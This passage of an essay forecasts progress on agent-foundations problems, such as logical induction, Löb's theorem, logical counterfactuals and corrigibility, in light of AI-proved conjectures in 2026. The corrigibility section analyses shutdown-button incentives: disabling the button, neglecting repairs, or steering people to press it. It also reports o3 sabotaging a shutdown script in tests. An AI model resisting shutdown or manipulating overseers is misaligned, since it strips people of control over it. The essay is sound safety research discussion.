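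But the same adjustment applies to the future. If the field stays as small as it was, the next 20 years will count as only two years of work, and the chance of a solution in that time is about 5% instead of 20%. If it immediately grows to 144 researchers, the chance is about 28%. Lack of effort is a good explanation for the lack of past progress, but it also lowers the forecast unless effort is about to increase. Pace's second reason matters here because if most newcomers work on something else, hiring them doesn't speed up the work.

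This version probably overstates the adjustment. AI Impacts's half-life is in calendar years, which include long periods when few or no people were working on a given conjecture. Few of the conjectures can have had 144 able mathematicians working on them for a century. If a typical one occupied ten or twenty people at a time, agent foundations has had a normal amount of attention, and the unadjusted figures are closer to the truth. Manheim also acknowledged that the problem might be unsolvable. He wrote that if the whole world had joined Russell and Whitehead in trying to reduce mathematics to logic, people might have reached Gödel's theorems sooner but would otherwise have wasted their time.

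### What happened to well-posed problems in 2026

All these calculations assume that a class of problems keeps the same half-life, but that stopped being true for well-posed mathematical problems in 2026.

The change began with smaller problems. In 1983 the mathematician Yurii Nesterov proposed a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, but neither he nor anyone else could prove for 42 years that it always settles there rather than swinging back and forth forever. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu of UCLA proved it in October 2025 with the help of ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave him one faulty proof after another, and he kept the correct parts and fed them back. He had a simplified version after about 12 hours over three days, and the full result a few days later.

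By the end of 2026, AI had proved several of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and computer science.

| Problem | Posed | Proved | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 |
| VP ≠ VNP | late 1970s | November 2026 | almost 50 |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | October 2026 | 24 |

The Riemann hypothesis says that the numbers at which the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some easily described exceptions. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. In early October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that none of the other zeros lies in the outer quarter of the strip where they could have been. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the hypothesis that he found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language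 in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it within a day, and several independent programs confirmed that it is valid and proves the right statement.

The Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Suppose a puzzle is known either to have a solution that satisfies 99% of the rules or to have none that satisfies more than 1%. The conjecture implies that it is extremely hard for a computer to tell which case holds, provided that each unknown has enough possible values. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, heard rumors of OpenAI's proof on September 11, and that three computer scientists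 hurried to publish their own milestone before the proof came out.

VP ≠ VNP is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant of a very large table, but Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no quick way to calculate the permanent by adding and multiplying. Anthropic published a proof on November 23, and OpenAI published another later that day. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explained that people had seen the problem since the 1970s as a warm-up for proving that P does not equal NP, which is still open.

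Experts did not see how close these proofs were. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, at a dinner the night before the news about the Riemann hypothesis, someone asked him whether AI would need "several more years" to prove it. The half-life would have misled a forecaster too. In 2020, when AI Impacts updated its list, a half-life of 117 years gave each of the three conjectures about a 3.5% chance of being solved within six years, and gave a chance of roughly 1 in 23,000 that all three would be.

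That figure exaggerates the surprise because these three conjectures are famous successes picked after the event. In Quanta's article on Ryu, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that AI was achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". To measure the change fairly, we need to know how many problems the AI systems attempted, which two companies have published.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that in May 2026 Google DeepMind's best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. OpenAI released a much larger set of results in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems OpenAI had given its model at about 4,000. The model had results on 372 of them. It fully solved 63% of those and solved special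 cases of another 27%.

That makes about 234 complete solutions by one model, or nearly 6% of the problems it attempted. With a half-life of 117 years, mathematicians would have taken about ten years to solve 6%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's 4,000 problems differ from those on AI Impacts's list, and OpenAI had spent years building the model. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis came less than two months after these results.

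Replacing the old half-life with a shorter one wouldn't fix the forecast, because solutions now come in bursts that depend on when companies finish new models. Running the same model again on the 3,600 or so problems it failed to solve would probably solve far fewer than another 6%, but a better model might solve many of them at once. A problem's age and the number of people working on it are therefore much less useful for forecasting than they used to be.

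The forecast changes only for problems with an agreed test. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) remarked that everyone in mathematics and theoretical computer science who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems" was now in the same position. When a problem is stated exactly, a computer can check millions of lines of reasoning that no person has read. Nobody can check a proposed definition of an agent that way, because the question is whether the definition captures what people meant.

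If AI cuts the time needed to solve a well-posed problem to almost nothing, only the first stage, stating the problem exactly, remains. With the same made-up half-life of 117 years for that stage, the chance of a theory within a century rises from 12% to 45%, and the chance within ten years rises from 0.2% to 6%. The 45% and 6% figures assume that people will state the problem no faster than before, so they are too low if AI can also help with problems that are not yet well-posed.

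## Which agent-foundations problems fit which comparison?

The problems on the 2014 agenda differ greatly in how well defined they are. Some are nearly well-posed, so AI might solve them the way it proved famous conjectures in 2026, but others still lack a definition that researchers accept. The forecasts so far treat a theory of agents as one problem, or as several equally hard ones. A forecaster might do better to look for a separate comparison for each problem.

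The danger is that anyone who splits the field finely enough can find a flattering comparison for every piece. Asking the same four questions about each problem makes this harder:

- Can people state the problem exactly?
- Do they agree on what would count as a solution?
- Does the solution depend on a concept whose meaning people dispute?
- Could observations of real people or machines count against a proposed solution?

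Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis exactly, don't dispute its concepts, and agree that a proof would settle it, so they don't need observations. Newcomb's problem also has exact numbers, but people disagree about what would solve it because they disagree about what makes a choice rational.

### Logical uncertainty

A theory of logical uncertainty should explain how confident to be in a mathematical statement before anyone has proved or disproved it. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a criterion called logical induction, which treats confidence as a price. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who is 10% confident in a statement will buy or sell its share for 10 cents. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process proves theorems one by one.

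According to Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, the prices must not allow an unlimited profit for any trader who can lose only a limited amount and whose calculations run in polynomial time (roughly, they don't become unmanageably long as the days go by).

This condition makes the reasoner learn to trust a pattern long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a simple program writes down one new statement a day, and all the statements are true, but their proofs take longer and longer to find. If the reasoner always prices them at 30 cents, a trader who has noticed the pattern can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and then buy another. The trader never risks more than 30 cents and gains 70 cents each time, forever. The condition rules this out, so the price of each day's new statement must approach $1. If no efficient trader can find a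 pattern in the very distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10 cents, as common sense suggests.

Garrabrant's group proved that such prices exist by giving an algorithm that finds them. Each day it adds traders from a list of all the efficient ones, limits what each can lose and combines their orders. It then searches for prices at which the combined orders can't make money, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the criterion covers only traders whose orders change gradually with the price. For example, a trader who buys below 40 cents and sells above that must do neither at exactly 40.

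Several other properties follow from the same condition. The prices converge, and their limits obey the laws of probability. Researchers had wanted some of these properties for years but had achieved them only separately, with different algorithms. As with Shannon's measure of information, these consequences support the definition better than its plausibility does.

The logical induction algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. Someone could replace its prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the sequence would still meet the logical induction criterion. This helps explain why researchers disagree about how useful the result is for alignment. Logical induction also hasn't yet answered a question that engineers were already asking, as Shannon's theorem did.

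### Trust in successors

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system, that the action serves its goal. It is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule in the same system. The agent can't predict what the successor will do, but it knows the successor will prove that an action serves the goal before taking it. To approve building the successor, the agent needs to know that any action the system proves to serve the goal does serve it.

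Löb's theorem makes this nearly impossible. The theorem is that a system that proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true" already proves the statement itself. So the agent can get the assurance it needs only for actions it could already prove good itself. It would have to do the successor's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

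An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. For example, an agent that uses arithmetic plus an axiom saying that everything arithmetic proves is true can trust a successor that uses arithmetic alone. An agent with ten such axioms, each saying that everything provable from arithmetic and the earlier axioms is true, can approve a successor with nine. If each successor has one fewer axiom, the tenth has none left, although each machine was supposed to be more capable than the last.

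An agent can also fail by trusting its successors too easily. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day it likes, and puts this off whenever it is sure that its successor will press it. If every successor reasons the same way and trusts the next one, none of them ever presses the button. Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox.

Probabilities help a little. A logical inductor comes to trust its own future probabilities, so if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it will give it roughly 90% or more now. But this trust covers only the reasoner's own later beliefs, not the beliefs of a successor with a different design or what any successor will do with its beliefs.

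Löb's theorem can also create trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Levine describes a program called FairBot that can read its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate. A program also can't exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates, as long as arithmetic proves only true statements about what the programs do.

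A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. The mathematician Andrew Critch has shown that two FairBots that only check proofs up to a certain length will still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but nobody knows how high it has to be. Levine lists this as an open problem and hopes that an explicit bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". A mathematician or an AI could solve this problem without any opinion about what an agent is. A group led by Duclaux has already used an automated system to write proofs of this kind of cooperation and checked them in Lean.

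The question of when to trust a successor is harder to classify. Researchers agree on what Löb's theorem rules out, but not on what would justify trust when no proof is available. Hilbert's group was in a similar position after Gödel, when the limit was exact but people still argued about which weaker guarantee would be worth having.

### Logical counterfactuals

An agent that can take either $5 or $10 should take the $10, but a program that reasons about its own source code can get this wrong. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem.

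Suppose the program tries to prove what it will receive under each choice and then picks the better choice. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. So if the program takes the $5, the sentence "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true only because it doesn't take the $10.

Suppose the program finds a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing" before any other proof. It will then take the $5. The first half of the statement is true because the program receives $5, and the second half is true because it never takes the $10. So the statement is true if it is provable, and the system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and the program can find a proof that leads it to take the smaller amount. The reasoning is almost the same as for the two FairBots, but here the result is a mistake.

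The program's "if" differs from what people mean when they ask what would happen if they took the $10. We can imagine that a match was never struck without changing the laws of nature. But the output of a fixed program is a mathematical fact, like a digit of pi. If we suppose that it is different, we contradict arithmetic, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. We therefore have to decide which other mathematical facts should change along with the output. An exact copy of the program would presumably change its output too. It's less clear whether the same holds for a program that performs the same calculation by another method, or for a person who merely thinks in a similar way. Functional decision theory, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, needs a way to decide such cases.

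One patch is to have the program immediately take any option it proves it won't take. A consistent system then can't prove that the program will leave the $10. For idealized programs that can search through all proofs, this blocks the bad argument. But this trick avoids one wrong answer without defining the right one.

Another idea is to use conditional probabilities. While a logical inductor is still unsure what it will do, it can put a price on "I get $10, given that I take the $10". But traders can profit from correcting this price only if the agent sometimes takes the $10. An agent that wrongly believes the $10 is a trap may never take it, and so may never correct that belief.

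Researchers can state individual examples exactly, such as the five-and-ten problem. They can't state the general problem exactly because that requires defining a logical counterfactual, and agreement about easy cases has not led to a definition.

### Corrigibility

In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong tried to write down a goal for an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted the agent to shut down when someone pressed the button and do its normal work otherwise. They wanted it neither to prevent people from pressing the button nor to get them to press it, and to build the same behavior into any successors.

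The obvious goal rewards the agent for working until somebody presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down after that. But if the agent expects 100 points from working and 10 from shutting down, it has a reason to disable the button. If shutting down is worth more than working, it has a reason to get somebody to press the button.

Armstrong had suggested compensating the agent. If shutting down comes with a bonus of 90 points, the agent gets 100 either way and is indifferent to the button. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. If repairing a broken wire loses it even one point, it will leave the wire broken, and it may build successors that have no button.

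The bonus can also give the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose a project scores 100 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and has a 50% chance of success. The bonus has to match the project's average score when nobody presses the button. If people press it at random, that average is 50. But if the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the project fails, the button goes unpressed only when the project succeeds. The average rises to 100 and the bonus rises with it, so the agent doubles its expected score without making the project any more likely to succeed. Changing how the bonus is calculated can remove this incentive, but the agent still has no reason to keep the button working. None of the proposals in the 2015 paper met all the requirements.

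The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved that agents which satisfy a few innocent-looking conditions will often have a reason to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed. Thornley's solution drops von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumption that an agent can compare any two gambles. The agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, so it would have no reason to accept a worse outcome in order to run longer.

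In these models the button is either pressed or not, and researchers can agree on whether a proposal works. Outside the models, an agent can also influence the people who decide whether to press the button. If the agent talks them out of pressing it, it may be informing or manipulating them, and there is no accepted definition that separates the two.

Corrigibility is easier to test than the other problems, because researchers can try to switch AI systems off and watch what they do. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Good behavior in such tests is weaker evidence than bad behavior, since a more capable system might behave differently. Similarly, the hydrogen bomb's designers were wrong about the large explosion despite having plenty of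 data from smaller ones.

### Recent progress on embedded prediction

The 2014 agenda left open which worlds an embedded predictor should consider and how to define simplicity among them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer. Most of the team works at Google, and it includes Marcus Hutter, who helped develop the measure of intelligence that the 2014 agenda criticized.

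Their agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent, so it predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions converge on the truth, even when other agents are learning at the same time.

It is hard to make sure that the true universe is on the list. Solomonoff's predictor considers every world that a computer program could generate, but no program can do what the predictor does, so its list leaves out any world that contains such a predictor. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Fallenstein and others described in 2015. It answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program itself uses the device. A program could query the device about whether the program is more likely than not to print a 1, then do the opposite of the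 answer. The device avoids the contradiction by answering at random. If it returns yes half the time, the program prints a 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

With this device, the agents can predict one another without an endless regress of guesses about guesses. Because they favor simple worlds, they also come to expect similar agents to behave similarly. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. A world with two unrelated agents of this size needs about 2,000 bits to describe them, while a world with two copies needs only a little over 1,000. If each extra bit halves a world's weight, the world with copies starts out roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. An agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own copy therefore treats its choice to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

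This is progress on a problem that the agenda could only describe. But no ordinary computer can do exactly what a reflective oracle does, so the theory doesn't yet describe an embedded agent that people could build. The agents also choose by evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this is rational for embedded agents, but a causal decision theorist would reply that cooperating with a copy doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. The theory advances the mathematics of prediction but leaves this dispute about choice unresolved.

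The framework may be testable. Agents built on language models also predict both their inputs and their own actions, so researchers could check whether they treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do.

### The problems side by side

| Problem | Exact statement? | Agreed solution? | Disputed concept | Check against real systems? | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
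| Logical uncertainty | Yes | Mostly, for the long run | Hardly any | Weak | Information theory |
| Embedded prediction | Yes, with an imaginary device | For prediction, but not for choice | Rational choice | Possible | Solomonoff induction |
| Trust in successors | Yes, for agents that rely on proofs | Partly | A good enough reason for trust | Hardly any | Hilbert's program after Gödel |
| Corrigibility | Yes, for a simple button | For a simple button | Manipulation | Yes | Nuclear physics, with small tests first |
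| Logical counterfactuals | Only for single examples | No | What would have happened | Hardly any | Newcomb's problem |

These judgments are rough, and some depend on philosophical views. For example, someone who accepts evidential decision theory may think that agents need only conditional probabilities, and so would remove logical counterfactuals from the list.

No single comparison fits every row, so a forecast for an individual problem should start from that problem's class. A forecast for the whole theory shouldn't average the rows, because a complete theory requires solving every problem. Suppose one problem belongs to the fast class from the earlier illustration, with a 75% chance of being solved in the next 20 years, and another belongs to the slow class, with a 1.4% chance. If they are independent, the chance of solving both is about 1%, while the chance of solving at least one is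 about 75%. A forecaster should therefore look at the easier problems to judge whether the field will produce something valuable, and at the hardest to judge whether it will complete the theory.

Success on one problem is also limited evidence about the others. Researchers solve the easier ones first, and logical induction left the problem of counterfactuals unsolved. But Löb's theorem comes up in the five-and-ten, FairBot and successor problems, so one new idea about self-reference might help with several of them.

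### If a small team could do it, could fast AIs?

In 2013 Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, argued that people who think a small team could make AI safe should expect AI to be able to do it too. AIs that thought 1,200 times as fast as people would do 50 years of thinking in about 15 days. So if 10 to 50 people could do the job in less than 50 years, 100 to 500 of these AIs should manage it in less than a month, even if they were not much cleverer than people.

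Wei Dai replied that an AI might be a powerful planner but unable to solve philosophical problems. It would then be better at making AI more capable than at making it safe. Shulman thought it would be close enough if the AI could accurately predict what human philosophers would conclude. In the meantime, people could give it smaller tasks, such as finding a machine-checkable proof of a lemma or predicting how useful a researcher would find each of ten papers.

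AI can now prove mathematical statements better than almost anyone, as the proofs of 2026 show. Researchers can give it any problem in agent foundations that they can state exactly, such as how long FairBot's search must be.

AI also does well on research that is judged by a score rather than a proof. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen.

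Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was picked from about 150, so its score was partly luck. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

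Choosing the tests that defined each failure is the part of the work that resembles agent foundations, and people had already done it. A low score on a power-seeking test isn't a definition of power seeking. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes its evaluations as only proxies for real misalignment, and says nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

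### Can AI judge research?

Shulman's other task, predicting what a researcher will find useful, has proved much harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

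With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Still, if judging research took the same kind of skill as proving theorems, a model that can prove famous conjectures should have done far better than this.

Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53%. After the discussion, Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that the researchers felt strongly about, and agreement rose to 68%. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues also left out pairs with similar scores. Experts therefore have trouble agreeing even about proposals for experiments, which somebody could eventually run. They would probably agree less about which definition of a logical counterfactual is worth pursuing.

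Another test suggests that models are better at finding a research direction than at working out how to pursue it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals covered much the same tasks and methods as the published papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who rated proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were not generally good ideas that researchers had missed.

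### Will AI philosophy lag behind AI mathematics?

Wei Dai, who has worried about this gap for years, discussed whether AI's wisdom must lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science in an interview with Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. People understand the methods of mathematics and science well enough to have written some of them down, such as in the axioms of set theory and Solomonoff's model, but they have nothing comparable for philosophy. Wei Dai would therefore find it suspicious if the same AI techniques worked as well for philosophy as for mathematics and science.

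The danger is that AI may have to make philosophical decisions quickly. Wei Dai imagines a well-intentioned AI that has to decide which alliances to join, how to modify itself and how to treat other AIs, while events move too fast for people to follow. It can't ask its users, who may be bad at philosophy, and it can't reliably predict what they would think after years of reflection.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, the gap is less likely, because AI that masters the other sciences may well master philosophy by similar means. But if progress were fast enough, even a small difference in speed could open a large gap.

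One critic replied that what matters is how reality corrects mistakes, not whether we call philosophy a science. An AI that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will soon fail at practical tasks, but a mistaken moral theory may never cause it trouble. The 2026 evidence fits this reply, since the models did well when a score or proof could show whether they were right and poorly when they had to rely on judgment.

However, AI models' judgment is improving. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tested models on subjects such as decision theory and AI risk. Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of 407 questions about situations where an agent faces accurate predictors or near copies of itself. Questions about which decision theory a model prefers are in a separate set that doesn't count toward the score. Working out what a theory implies is a nearly well-posed problem,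 even when choosing the theory isn't.

In a harder part of the index, models rate 1,461 arguments against various positions. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, points out that people can often judge an argument even when they dispute its conclusion. The best models still score well below the estimated ceiling on this part. But scores on the whole index have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach this ceiling about a year after their August 2026 report. That would be a much shorter lag than Wei Dai fears. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a perfect score would show that a model judges arguments as Cooper does, not that it can settle questions on which good human judges disagree.

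AI could help with those questions before anyone trusts its judgment. A proof that an agent using a particular definition of a logical counterfactual would take the $5 is enough to reject that definition, even though nobody can prove that a definition captures what people mean. If the definition is exact, searching for such a proof is a well-posed problem. An AI that is good at mathematics could therefore test many proposed definitions and discard most of them, leaving researchers to argue only about the rest.
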